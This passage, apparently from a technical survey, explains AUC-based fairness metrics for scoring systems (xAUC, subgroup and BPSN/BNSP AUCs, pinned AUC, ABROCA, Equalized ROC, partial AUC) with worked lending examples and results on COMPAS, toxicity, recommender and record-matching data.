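The overstatement can be much larger. Suppose two groups are the same size, 80% of the first and 20% of the second would repay, and the bank gives everyone in the first group a score of .80 and everyone in the second a score of .20. Within each group, all the scores are tied, so the AUC is .50. Yet 64% of all positive-negative pairs consist of a good borrower from the first group and a defaulter from the second, and the scores rank all of these pairs correctly. With half credit for ties, the pooled AUC is .80, even though the scores depend only on group membership.

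### The COMPAS experiment

Kallus and Zhou tested xAUC on the data behind the COMPAS dispute, using 6,167 people and 402 features that included age and prior arrests. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the data and evaluated it on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits. They did not use the COMPAS scores themselves, which come in only ten levels.

A positive here is a person who did not reoffend within two years, and a high score favours the defendant. PATTERN uses the opposite convention. The paper defines negatives as violent reoffenders, which leaves unclear how it treated people who reoffended without violence. Standard errors are in parentheses.

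| Comparison | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders and reoffenders of this group (AUC) | .737 (.011) | .701 (.018) |
| Non-reoffenders of this group, reoffenders of the other (xAUC) | .604 (.023) | .813 (.018) |
| Non-reoffenders of this group, all reoffenders | .698 (.012) | .781 (.015) |
| All non-reoffenders, reoffenders of this group | .766 (.012) | .641 (.019) |

The within-group AUCs differ by .036, less than twice the standard error of the difference, but the cross-group AUCs differ by .209 in favour of white defendants, about seven times the standard error. When a Black defendant who did not reoffend is compared with a white defendant who did, the Black defendant has the more favourable score only 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The figure is 81% for a white defendant who did not reoffend compared with a Black defendant who did.

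The last two rows of the table show a variant called balanced xAUC, which compares one group's positives with all negatives, or all positives with one group's negatives. The racial gap is .083 when each race's non-reoffenders are compared with all reoffenders, and .125 when each race's reoffenders are compared with all non-reoffenders. More of the disparity therefore comes from the model's lenient scoring of white people who went on to reoffend. Kallus and Zhou also counted how many non-reoffenders of the other race ranked above each reoffender, and found 15 white reoffenders who outranked nearly all the Black non-reoffenders. A developer could start by checking those 15 records.

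The choice of model had little to do with the xAUC disparity, since a second algorithm, designed for ranking, gave xAUCs of .599 and .827. Poor calibration did not cause it either. A calibrated score can produce an xAUC disparity when base rates differ, as explained in a later section.

The same analysis of three other datasets found smaller disparities.

| Data and positive outcome | Groups | Within-group AUCs | xAUCs |
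|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham: heart disease within ten years | Men, women | .768, .768 | .795, .737 |
| German credit: repaid the loan | Under 25, older | .726, .788 | .708, .802 |
| Adult census: income above $50,000 | Black, white | .923, .898 | .865, .944 |

In the Framingham heart study, the AUC among men and the AUC among women were equal to three decimal places. But a man who would develop heart disease outranked a healthy woman more often than a woman who would develop it outranked a healthy man. If a clinic offered preventive care to the top-ranked patients, some women who needed it would lose their places to men who did not.

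To see what equal xAUCs would require, Kallus and Zhou passed the Black defendants' scores through an S-shaped curve and tuned its steepness until the disparity nearly vanished. The xAUCs became .724 and .716, and the pooled AUC fell from .743 to .730. The fitted curve raises a score of .50 to about .59. If the original scores were calibrated, half of the Black defendants at .50 would not reoffend, so .59 overstates their chance of not reoffending. Kallus and Zhou used this adjustment to illustrate how much one would have to distort the scores, and they recommend xAUC for diagnosis rather than as a target.

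### Metrics for toxic-comment classifiers

Jigsaw, a Google unit, ran into the problem of shifted scores in software that rates how toxic an online comment is. Its early classifier had learned to associate words such as "gay" with abuse. A positive in this setting is a toxic comment, and a group consists of the comments that mention some identity. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare each such subgroup with the rest of the data, which they call the background. They use three AUCs:

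- Subgroup AUC is the within-group AUC of the comments that mention the identity.
- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC is the probability that a toxic background comment outscores a harmless comment that mentions the identity. A low value warns of false positives in the subgroup.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC is the probability that a toxic comment that mentions the identity outscores a harmless background comment. A low value warns of false negatives in the subgroup.

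BPSN and BNSP are the two directions of xAUC with the background as the second group. Borkan and colleagues add a different kind of measure, the average equality gap, which compares positives with positives or negatives with negatives. For positives it is

½ − P(a background positive outscores a subgroup positive).

It runs from −.5, when every subgroup positive scores lower than every background positive, to .5, when every one scores higher. The version for negatives has the same form. (The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves, but that formula gives the opposite sign.)

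They simulated several kinds of bias to find out which metrics would respond.

| Simulated subgroup | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Gap, positives | Gap, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores slightly too high | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 | .42 | .42 |
| Scores much too high | 1.00 | .76 | 1.00 | .50 | .50 |
| Scores much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | .77 | −.50 | −.50 |
| Positives and negatives hard to separate | .93 | .99 | .99 | −.48 | .48 |
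| Scores more spread out, no overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −.02 | .02 |

The AUCs respond only when a shift is large enough to put a positive below a negative, while the average equality gap also responds to smaller shifts. Whether a small shift matters depends on the use. In the first row, one threshold could still separate almost all toxic comments from harmless ones in both groups, but a moderator working down the list would reach the subgroup's comments first. None of the metrics responds to the last row.

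The two-group example shows a similar limitation. Group A's positives outscore group B's in eight of 16 pairs, so the average equality gap for positives is zero. Yet at a threshold of .62, the bank lends to half of A's good borrowers and all of B's. Borkan and colleagues prove only that a gap of zero guarantees equal TPRs at some threshold. In this example, both TPRs are .50 at thresholds between .70 and .75.

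They then tested two versions of the classifier on 77,000 comments built from templates, half of them toxic. For comments containing "homosexual", the first version had an excellent subgroup AUC of .98 but a BPSN AUC of only .43, meaning that harmless comments with the word outscored toxic background comments more often than not. Extra training data raised the BPSN AUC to .91 in the second version. But the average equality gap for negatives only fell from .50 to .45, so harmless comments with the word still outscored other harmless comments 95% of the time.

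Templates make an easy test, so Borkan and colleagues also had people label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mention. In these comments, the improvement appeared mainly in those under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra training data. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths.

### Why pinned AUC gave misleading results

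In 2018, Dixon and colleagues, from the same team, had tried to summarize all this in one number, called Pinned AUC. It is an ordinary AUC computed on a mixture of the subgroup's comments and an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues advised against using it unless every group has the same base rate.

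Pinned AUC is a pooled AUC, and its four weights depend on how many toxic and harmless comments each half contains. Deleting half of the harmless comments containing "gay" from the template test set raised the share of toxic comments in that subgroup from 50% to about 67%. The classifier's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from .87 to .91, although the classifier had not changed.

The rise comes from the change in weights. With balanced data, each comparison counts for 25%. After the deletion, the BPSN comparison, between the subgroup's harmless comments and the background's toxic ones, counts for only about 17%. The classifier did worst on this comparison, with an AUC of .57. Real data would produce the same distortion, because abuse is more common in comments that mention some groups. In the comments labelled by people, 8% were toxic overall, against 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. Reporting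 the component AUCs separately avoids the problem, since the number of positives and negatives then affects only how precise each estimate is.

### Clicks and matching records

Recommender systems have their own version of these metrics. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a recommender already in use. They treated an item the user clicked as the positive and an unclicked item as the negative, and measured how often the clicked item ranked higher. The survey *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) sets out their three criteria. Pairwise fairness requires clicked items from each group to be equally likely to rank above an unclicked item, whatever the unclicked item's group. Intra-group pairwise fairness requires this when both items belong to the same group, and inter-group pairwise fairness when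 they belong to different groups. All three compare items with the same level of engagement, so a clicked item the user immediately abandons is not treated the same as one the user enjoys.

By the overall criterion, the system ranked the subgroup's items too low when engagement was low and slightly too high when it was high. In comparisons within groups, items outside the subgroup had a 14.9% advantage, but this disappeared once Beutel and colleagues removed comparisons between very similar items. The gap in comparisons between groups was far larger, and they concentrated on reducing it. Items outside the subgroup won more often against subgroup items than against each other, which suggests that the model was using the difference between the groups to rank items.

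A click is a weaker label than a repaid loan because it depends on the system ranking an item highly enough for users to see it. A group that the system has always ranked low will therefore have fewer positives to evaluate.

In *Entity Matching with AUC-Based Fairness*, Nilforoushan, Wu and Milani (2022) introduced an AUC-based metric for record matching that covers errors both within and between subpopulations. They used it to show bias in a leading matching technique, then reduced the bias by adding synthetic training examples. According to *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024), the 2022 metric follows Kallus and Zhou's. In record matching, a cross-group comparison is between a true match in one group and a non-match in the other, so it involves two pairs of records rather than two people.

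This breakdown matters more for matching software than for most systems, because a minority's results can have almost no effect on the pooled AUC. In the earlier example of two databases of 1,000 people, under the either-record rule, comparisons between the minority's true matches and its own non-matches carry only 7% of the weight in the pooled AUC. If the minority's AUC fell from .99 to .80, the pooled AUC would drop by less than .02.

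### Five elementary comparisons

By 2019, researchers working on text, recommendations and risk scores had produced many overlapping definitions of AUC-based fairness. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, showed that all of them are weighted sums of the same five elementary comparisons. In the table, A⁺ > B⁻ means that a random positive of group A outscores a random negative of group B.

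| | Elementary comparison | Value in the two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | P(B⁻ > A⁻) − ½ | .0625 |
| C₂ | ½ − P(B⁺ > A⁺) | 0 |
| C₃ | P(A⁺ > A⁻) − P(B⁺ > A⁻) | −.25 |
| C₄ | P(B⁺ > A⁻) − P(A⁺ > B⁻) | .125 |
| C₅ | P(A⁺ > B⁻) − P(B⁺ > B⁻) | .125 |

C₁ and C₂ are average equality gaps, up to sign. C₄ is the xAUC disparity between B and A. C₃ compares how well each group's positives do against A's negatives, and C₅ makes the same comparison against B's negatives. The AUC gap is C₃ + C₄ + C₅, because the cross-group terms cancel and leave P(A⁺ > A⁻) − P(B⁺ > B⁻). In the two-group example, the AUC gap is −.25 + .125 + .125 = 0, even though none of its three components is zero.

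Vogel and colleagues prove that this family contains every equality between AUCs that holds whenever the two groups have identical score distributions. An equality that failed in that case could not serve as a fairness criterion, because enforcing it would make the system favour one group. Their definition of BNSP fairness, which differs slightly from the original, compares each group's positives with all negatives, making it a balanced xAUC. They also prove limits on what any member of the family can guarantee, which the next section covers.

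### Why equalizing one comparison does not settle the others

Kallus and Zhou adjusted the model's scores in the COMPAS data to equalize the xAUCs. This brought the xAUCs within .01 of each other but could not change the gap between the AUCs within each race. They also proved that equalizing the groups' TPRs at every threshold instead makes the xAUC disparity equal to the difference between the within-group AUCs. Suppose a bank does this by rescaling group B's scores so that the positives of both groups have the same score distribution. A's positives are then interchangeable with B's, so xAUC(A, B) equals the AUC within B, and xAUC(B, A) equals the AUC within A. Equalizing the TPRs therefore cannot remove the xAUC disparity if the score separates positives from negatives better in one group than in the other.

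Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Minimax AUC Fairness* that a system can satisfy both equalities and still be unfair. They imagine a hiring tool for which both within-group AUCs are 80% and both cross-group AUCs are 60%. A qualified woman outranks an unqualified woman 80% of the time but an unqualified man only 60% of the time. The same holds for men with the roles reversed, so the AUC gap and the xAUC disparity are both zero. But if most applicants are men, a qualified woman competes mostly against people she has only a 60% chance of outranking. Yang and colleagues conclude that all four AUCs should be equal.

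The logic holds, but the numbers are extreme. If scores follow normal curves and both within-group AUCs are .80, two equal cross-group AUCs must be at least about .72. They can fall to .60 only if the score distributions have odd shapes, such as several separate clusters.

Yang and colleagues did not try to force the four values to be equal, because a model can achieve that by getting worse at the comparisons it does well. Instead they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the idea of judging an arrangement by its worst-off position, and train the model to maximize the lowest of the four:

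maximize the minimum of AUC(A, A), AUC(A, B), AUC(B, A) and AUC(B, B),

where the first letter gives the positive's group and the second the negative's. During training, the algorithm gives extra weight to whichever comparison currently has the most errors and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total. The pooled AUC is an average of the same four numbers, so raising the lowest need not reduce it.

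Yang and colleagues' method worked reasonably well in tests on four public datasets. On the census data, its pooled AUC was .901, against .902 for a model trained without regard to groups, and the lowest of its four AUCs was 95% of the highest. On their version of the COMPAS data, the lowest was 96% of the highest, compared with 94% for a method that equalized only the cross-group AUCs. Forcing all four to be equal produced similar ratios but reduced the pooled AUC considerably. When Yang and colleagues applied their method only to the cross-group comparisons, it brought the cross-group AUCs close together but did not reliably fix the within-group ones.

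Maximizing the minimum also has a drawback, since it doesn't directly target disparities above the minimum. In the two-group example, the lowest values are the two within-group AUCs of .75, so the algorithm would try to raise those first and would not address the difference between the cross-group AUCs of .875 and 1.00. If the bank halved group B's scores, the lowest value would be the .50 for B's positives against A's negatives, and the algorithm would try to raise that first.

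### Newer methods for training and adjusting scores

A developer who would rather set a tolerance can use the method in *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2023), which maximizes pooled AUC while keeping the difference between any two chosen AUCs below a set limit. The two AUCs can be within-group, cross-group or the kind Borkan and colleagues use. Earlier methods had to process positive-negative pairs, whose number grows with the square of the dataset's size. This method handles one case at a time, but it replaces the count of misordered pairs with a smooth approximation.

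All these methods require group labels. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents one for data in which some of those labels are wrong. It requires that no group-level AUC exceed the pooled AUC under any pattern of labelling errors up to an assumed rate. The pooled AUC is a weighted average of the four group-level AUCs, so if none exceeds it, all four must be equal.

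They tested it by randomly flipping the recorded sex of some people in the census data. With half the labels flipped, the largest difference between a group-level AUC and the pooled AUC was .032, compared with .038 for the minimax method and .077 for a model with no fairness constraint. The pooled AUC was .898, compared with .913 without constraints. These results are hard to interpret because, with two groups and a random half of the labels wrong, a label contains no information about a person's sex. The fairness methods still roughly halved the disparity, so something other than the training labels must have produced much of the improvement.

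An organization that cannot retrain its model can adjust the scores afterwards. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the group with the lower xAUC and move its highest scores to the values at matching positions in the other group's distribution. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the share of the group's scores that moves. On synthetic data, bank-marketing data and COMPAS data grouped by sex, they report a higher pooled AUC than three earlier adjustment methods at every level of xAUC disparity. On 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism, a rival method reached a smaller disparity but lost much more AUC. FairPOT took six minutes on those records, while the slower of its main competitors took 35. A variant adjusts only the top 10% or 30% of all scores, for clinics that can follow up only the patients at highest risk.

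At its maximum setting, Liu and colleagues' adjustment gives both groups nearly the same distribution of scores, which amounts to demographic parity at every threshold. In the autism data, 3.1% of the boys and men and 1.0% of the girls and women had a diagnosis. A clinic that used the full adjustment would flag the same share of each sex, and a larger share of the flagged female patients than of the flagged male patients would have no diagnosis.

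## How equal areas hide unequal error rates, above all at the top of a ranking

An AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, so good performance for a group at some thresholds can offset poor performance at others. In the two-group example, both groups have an AUC of .75, but the threshold determines which group's good borrowers do better.

| Threshold | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | FPR, group A | FPR, group B |
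|---|---|---|---|---|
| .88 | .50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| .62 | .50 | 1.00 | 0 | .25 |
| .42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .50 | .25 |

At a cutoff of .88, the bank lends to half of group A's good borrowers and none of group B's. At .62, it lends to half of A's good borrowers and all of B's. At .42, it lends to every good borrower in both groups, but it also lends to half of A's defaulters and a quarter of B's.

The areas are equal because A's curve is higher over one range of FPRs and B's is higher by the same amount over another. From left to right, the four columns under A's curve have heights of .50, .50, 1.00 and 1.00, and those under B's have heights of 0, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00. Both sets add up to 3, so each area is 3/4 = .75. The curves cross at an FPR of .25. Below that, A's curve is higher because A's two best applicants outscore all its defaulters, while B's top-scoring applicant is a defaulter. Between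 .25 and .50, B's curve is higher because two of A's good borrowers score below two of its defaulters.

The same thing happens if the bank ranks all sixteen applicants together and takes a fixed number from the top.

| Shortlist | Places for A | Places for B | Share of A's positives included | Share of B's positives included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 0 | .50 | 0 |
| Top 5 | 2 | 3 | .50 | .50 |
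| Top 7 | 2 | 5 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Top 11 | 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An auditor who looked only at a shortlist of five would find equal opportunity. But a shortlist of two includes no one from group B, and a shortlist of seven includes all of B's good borrowers and only half of A's.

### What equal AUCs guarantee

Vogel and colleagues give the general result that two continuous ROC curves with the same area must meet somewhere between the corners, because a curve that stayed above the other all the way across would have the larger area. Equal areas guarantee nothing more, so the curves may meet at a threshold nobody would use and be far apart everywhere else.

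Two groups can have equal AUCs but unequal error rates, as in an invented example of a bank that scores loan applicants. In the first group, most creditworthy people score above .80, but a few score much lower. In the second, creditworthy people are spread fairly evenly between .60 and 1. People who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The AUCs are equal, yet at a threshold of .85 the bank rejects 30% of the creditworthy people in the first group and 60% in the second. With 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each group, 700 in the first would get loans, compared with 400 in the second.

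Only a threshold of .72 treats the two groups alike, rejecting 20% of the creditworthy people in each. But at that threshold the bank also lends to about 25% of the people who would default, which it may not be able to afford. Vogel and colleagues call this 25% the probability of default, but it is a false positive rate, and the share of loans that go bad also depends on the base rate. About 24% of the loans would go bad if half of all applicants would repay, but only about 3% if 90% would.

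The cross-group metrics also fail to detect the unequal error rates in this example. Defaulters have the same score distribution in both groups, so it makes no difference which group's defaulters a creditworthy person is compared with. All four AUCs, two within groups and two across them, are therefore equal. The AUC gap and the xAUC disparity are both zero, and the score even meets Yang and colleagues' stricter requirement that all four values match.

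### Matching the groups at chosen points

A bank could avoid the problem by requiring the positives of both groups to have the same score distribution, and likewise the negatives. That would satisfy every AUC-based criterion and equalized odds at every threshold. Vogel and colleagues think it asks too much, since it would often ruin the ranking. They propose to match the groups at a few points instead. For positives, they measure

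Δ(α) = (TPR of group 1 at the threshold where the TPR of group 0 is α) − α.

In the bank example, at a threshold of .85, the first group's TPR is .70 and the second group's is .40, so Δ(.70) = .40 − .70 = −.30. At a threshold of .72, both TPRs are .80, so Δ(.80) = 0. The measure for negatives uses FPRs in the same way. Because Δ compares the two groups at the same threshold, it changes when one group's scores shift, unlike a within-group AUC.

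The training algorithm then maximizes

AUC − Σ λₖ |Δ(αₖ)|,

where the weights λₖ set how much ranking accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap at each chosen point. A cautious bank would choose points with small values of α, which correspond to high thresholds. Closing the gap at a few points also limits it between them, though the guarantee is loose. Even if every score distribution were perfectly flat, constraints an eighth apart would only guarantee a gap of no more than .125 between them, plus whatever gap remained at the points themselves.

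Vogel and colleagues compared this method with AUC constraints on two datasets, using small neural networks. In the COMPAS data, a positive is a person who reoffended, so high scores are a disadvantage. Without constraints, the model ranked Black non-reoffenders above reoffenders more often than it did other non-reoffenders. An AUC constraint made the overall rates of these errors nearly equal. But in the top 25% of scores, where a court might set a threshold for denying bail, the model still made slightly more of these errors for Black defendants. Constraints at α = 1/8 and α = 1/4, for both positives and negatives, removed the difference throughout that region. Neither method lowered AUC much.

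In the census data, where positives are people who earn more than $50,000, the unconstrained model ranked low-earning men above high-earning women much more often than it ranked low-earning women above high-earning men. Equalizing the two cross-group AUCs fixed that imbalance but introduced a small bias against men among the top scores. High-earning women now tended to outscore high-earning men, while low-earning men outscored low-earning women.

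The formula for normally distributed scores explains this side effect. If all the variances are equal, the xAUCs match when

mean of women's positives − mean of men's negatives = mean of men's positives − mean of women's negatives,

which means that the midpoint between positives and negatives is the same for both sexes. If the model separates women better than men, the women's positives must then lie above the men's and the women's negatives below them. The constraint therefore moves the disparity to the two ends of the scale, and one end is where an employer or lender would make its decisions. Constraints at the same chosen points as before removed the difference almost completely in the top region, but with a more noticeable loss of AUC than on the COMPAS data.

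The method needs enough cases in every combination of group and label. Vogel and colleagues prove that the trained score's error relative to the best possible score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. But their bound on this error also grows with the inverse square of the rarest combination's share of the data. If that combination is minority positives, at 5% of the data, this factor is 400. A developer also has to know roughly where the threshold will be, although AUC was supposed to make that unnecessary.

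### A record-matching example that proves less than it seems

Moslemi and Milani argue that similar AUCs can hide meaningful bias. Their example is HierMatch, a neural record matcher, applied to finding duplicates in DBLP-ACM, a benchmark of publication records. The minority group consisted of pairs in which at least one record had an author with a female first name. The AUC was 93.33% for the minority and 93.94% for the majority, but the ROC curves differed, and each group's curve was higher over part of the range.

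Their own results table makes this a weak example. It gives the gaps between the two groups for the same matcher and dataset, shown here in percentage points.

| HierMatch on DBLP-ACM | Averaged over all thresholds | At .10 | At .50 | At .95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in TPR | 1.04 | 0 | .79 | .64 |
| Gap in TPR plus gap in FPR | 1.70 | .06 | 1.61 | .76 |
| Gap in rate of positive decisions | 3.89 | .05 | 4.85 | 3.49 |

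The average in the first row is the score bias for TPR, which a later section covers. The TPR gap is below one point at all three thresholds. The test set has about 444 true matches, so a gap of .79 points is fewer than four missed matches in either group.

At a threshold of .50, the gap in positive decisions is larger, at 4.85 points, but it mostly reflects a difference in base rates. The TPRs differ by .79 points and the FPRs by .82, and together they explain at most .82 points of the gap. The rest arises because true matches make up a larger share of one group's pairs. The paper's introduction describes a clear gap in TPR at middle thresholds, but it also calls the area of that gap the demographic parity bias, so the plot may show rates of positive decisions rather than TPRs.

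The ROC curves can still differ visibly, because a ROC curve spaces thresholds by FPR. Matching scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a long stretch of the curve may correspond to thresholds very close to 0, which nobody would use. HierMatch therefore shows that two curves with nearly equal areas can have different shapes, but not that the nearly equal AUCs hid a serious disparity at a usable threshold.

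DeepMatch, another matcher in the same table, gives better evidence that a gap can depend on the threshold. On a benchmark of Amazon and Google product listings, its TPR gap between Microsoft products and all others was 14 points at a threshold of .10, 1.35 points at .50 and 3.38 points at .95. But the paper does not report AUC by group for this case, so we can't tell whether comparing AUCs would have hidden the gap or revealed it.

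### Measuring the area between the curves

Gaps can't cancel if the metric ignores their sign. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA, which Baker and colleagues later recommended in their reply to the critique of AUC. With f for the FPR,

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(f) − ROC_B(f)| df.

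In the two-group example, A's curve is .50 higher than B's over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and .50 lower over the second, and the curves coincide after that. The signed area between them is .125 − .125 = 0, while the ABROCA is .125 + .125 = .25. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the ABROCA equals the AUC gap.

Gardner and colleagues tested ABROCA on models that predict which students will drop out of online courses. They rebuilt five models from earlier studies, trained them on about 3.1 million students in 44 courses, and tested them on another 1.1 million. They inferred gender from first names and left out students whose names were ambiguous. In one business course, the men's and women's ROC curves for a neural network crossed at four points, and its ABROCA was .043, compared with .013 to .017 for the other four models.

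| Model | Mean ABROCA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (LSTM) | .035 | .653 |
| Logistic regression | .035 | .669 |
| Support vector machine | .031 | .693 |
| Classification tree | .028 | .715 |
| Naive Bayes | .018 | .558 |

The classification tree had the highest AUC and the second-lowest ABROCA, so a more accurate model was not necessarily less fair. The naive Bayes model had the lowest ABROCA, but it predicted only slightly better than chance. ABROCA, like the AUC gap, is small when a model performs near chance for every group, so an auditor should report it together with each group's AUC.

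ABROCA can be at most .5 when both ROC curves stay above the diagonal. Gardner and colleagues write that it lies between .5 and 1 in most cases, but that is the usual range of an AUC, and all their results are far below .5. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) warns that ABROCA also varies from sample to sample. A later section covers sampling error.

Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the gap. In the two-group example, a reader can't tell from an ABROCA of .25 that group A does better at low FPRs and group B at higher ones. Gardner and colleagues accept this because they want equal accuracy for everyone, and a prediction that a student will drop out is neither good nor bad for the student in itself. For a loan, the direction matters. Gardner and colleagues also recommend plotting the curves, which shows the direction and location of each gap.

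The size of a gap relative to the rates can also matter. A drop in TPR from .10 to .05 halves a group's chances, while a drop from .95 to .90 barely changes them, yet both add the same amount to ABROCA if they cover the same range of FPRs. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) proposes a relative version of the metric and constructs two pairs of curves with similar ABROCA but different values on the relative version.

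### One point on the plot, two thresholds

A ROC plot doesn't show thresholds, so two groups can reach the same point at different scores. Suppose a third group, C, has scores half those of group B in the earlier example. The ABROCA between B and C is zero, although C gets no loans at a threshold of .62.

Hardt and colleagues call two groups' ROC curves matching if they cover the same points, and identical if they also reach each point at the same threshold. Only identical curves ensure equalized odds at every shared threshold. If the curves only match, as those of B and C do, the bank needs a separate threshold for each group to equalize odds.

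The same caution applies to points where curves cross. Gardner and colleagues write that choosing the threshold at any of the four crossing points in the business course would achieve equalized odds. That is true only if men and women reach the point at the same threshold, or if each sex has its own threshold. In the two-group example, both curves pass through the point where the FPR is .25 and the TPR is .50, but group A reaches it at a threshold of .60 and group B at .75. If the bank used .60 for everyone, A's TPR would be .50 and B's would be 1.00.

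A crossing point may also be a poor place to operate, as Hardt and colleagues point out. With thresholds of .60 and .75, the bank would lend to only half of the good borrowers in each group. It can do better by randomizing. In group B, a threshold of .70 gives an FPR of .25 and a TPR of .75. No single threshold gives that result in group A, but a coin toss does:

- A threshold of .90 gives an FPR of 0 and a TPR of .50.
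- A threshold of .45 gives an FPR of .50 and a TPR of 1.00.
- Choosing between them at random gives an average FPR of .25 and an average TPR of .75.

The bank would then satisfy equalized odds and lend to three quarters of the good borrowers in each group. But a coin toss would decide whether four of A's applicants got loans.

Hardt and colleagues show that, at each FPR, equalized odds limits every group to the highest TPR that the worst-served group can reach, counting these random mixtures. This gives a lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

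### Equalized ROC

*FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) proposes a criterion called Equalized ROC, which a score satisfies if corresponding points on the two groups' ROC curves are never more than ε apart. ABROCA averages the gaps between the curves, so a large gap over a narrow range may have little effect on it, but Equalized ROC limits the distance at every point. In the two-group example, the largest vertical gap is .50, twice the ABROCA.

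The result of Equalized ROC depends heavily on which points on the groups' curves are compared. The printed definition compares points at the same FPR, so groups B and C would pass perfectly even though C gets no loans at a threshold of .62. According to the appendix, Equalized ROC is equivalent to equalized odds, but the argument there adds the gap in TPR to the gap in FPR, which makes sense only for points at the same threshold. When the points are matched by threshold, the distance at .62 is 1.25 between B and C and .75 between A and B. A developer who wants equal error rates under a shared threshold needs the version in the appendix.

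To meet the criterion without retraining, Vummintala and colleagues lower the higher curve until it lies within ε of the other. They randomly replace some decisions in the better-served group with approvals or rejections made regardless of score. Adjusting the scores afterwards cannot raise the lower curve, because that would require better predictions. In the census data, the women's curve was up to .08 higher than the men's. Bringing the curves within .05 of each other made predictions worse for women without improving them for men, and reduced accuracy by less than .1%. Across all their experiments, accuracy fell by at most 2%.

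Their method also assumes that one curve lies mostly above the other, and they leave crossing curves to future work. They defend this by saying that the curves they examined crossed, if at all, only where the FPR was at most .20 or the TPR at least .50, and that practitioners typically avoid those regions. But many practitioners work there, so crossings in these regions are the ones most likely to affect people. A cautious lender and a recruiter with few interviews to offer both want a low FPR. The federal prison tool PATTERN has a TPR of .78 on its violent scale for men.

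### Why the top of a ranking counts for so little

AUC gives every positive-negative pair the same weight. Swapping a positive in first place with a negative in second lowers the AUC as much as swapping a positive in 901st place with a negative in 902nd. An employer who interviews only the top five candidates would notice only the first swap.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) states the same fact in terms of decisions. The Youden index J, which is TPR minus FPR at a given threshold, measures how much better a decision is than choosing people at random. AUC equals ½ plus the average of J over all possible shares of people selected, with every share weighted equally, so selecting the top 10% counts as much as selecting the top 90%.

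The two-group example shows that very different decisions can produce the same average. This table gives J when the bank selects the highest-scoring members of one group.

| Members selected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, group A | .25 | .50 | .25 | 0 | .25 | .50 | .25 | 0 |
| J, group B | −.25 | 0 | .25 | .50 | .75 | .50 | .25 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 2.00, so each group has an AUC of .75 (2.00/8 + ½). But if the bank selects two people from each group, it does as well as possible in group A and no better than chance in group B.

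Each group's AUC also gives the most weight to score thresholds where that group's scores are concentrated, so the weights differ between groups. If most men score between .60 and .80 and most women between .30 and .50, the men's AUC mainly reflects thresholds in the first range and the women's AUC those in the second. Neither AUC then describes how the two groups fare under one shared threshold.

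Baranovski proposes a policy Youden index that uses the same decision rule throughout. With π(s) for the probability that a decision-maker acts on a score of s,

J_π = average of π(s) among positives − average of π(s) among negatives.

Suppose the bank is equally likely to set its threshold at .88 or .62. The index is then .50 for group A and .375 for group B, a difference that the AUCs hide. But the index can also hide differences, because it subtracts the FPR from the TPR. A group with a TPR of .90 and an FPR of .40 would have the same index as one with a TPR of .50 and an FPR of 0, although the first group receives far more loans, both good and bad.

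AUC's low weight on the top of the ranking does the most harm when positives are rare. In the earlier example of two databases of 1,000 people, the minority has 200 true matches among 360,000 pairs of records. Suppose 200 false pairs outscore every true match, and the true matches outscore all the other false pairs. The AUC is 1 − 200/359,800 = .9994, yet a user who accepted the 200 highest-scoring pairs would merge records of different people in every case. If the majority's ranking were perfect, the AUC gap between the groups would be only .0006.

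### Partial AUC

A partial AUC is the area under part of the ROC curve, usually over the range of FPRs that the user would accept. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR there, which makes different ranges easier to compare.

| Range of FPR | Average TPR, group A | Average TPR, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to .25 | .50 | 0 |
| .25 to .50 | .50 | 1.00 |
| 0 to .50 | .50 | .50 |
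| 0 to 1 (the full AUC) | .75 | .75 |

The narrow ranges show that the score works better for A when the bank is strict and better for B when it is less strict. The range from 0 to .50 hides these differences because the curves cross inside it. An auditor must therefore choose a range narrow enough that gaps are unlikely to cancel, or use ABROCA over the same range, which Gardner and colleagues say requires only changing the limits of the integral.

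The same range of FPRs also corresponds to different thresholds in different groups. An FPR of .25 or less means a threshold above .55 in group A but above .40 in group B. A bank that uses one threshold for everyone could instead limit the comparison to a top share of the whole population, as Liu and colleagues do in one variant of their method.

### Top-k and exposure measures

When users see a list, an auditor can use top-k measures, which count who is in the first k places and ignore their order. These measures can compare the share of each group's members who make the list (demographic parity) or the share of each group's positives who do (equal opportunity). Both shares depend on everyone being ranked, so adding strong candidates from group B can push members of group A out of the top k without changing the AUC within group A.

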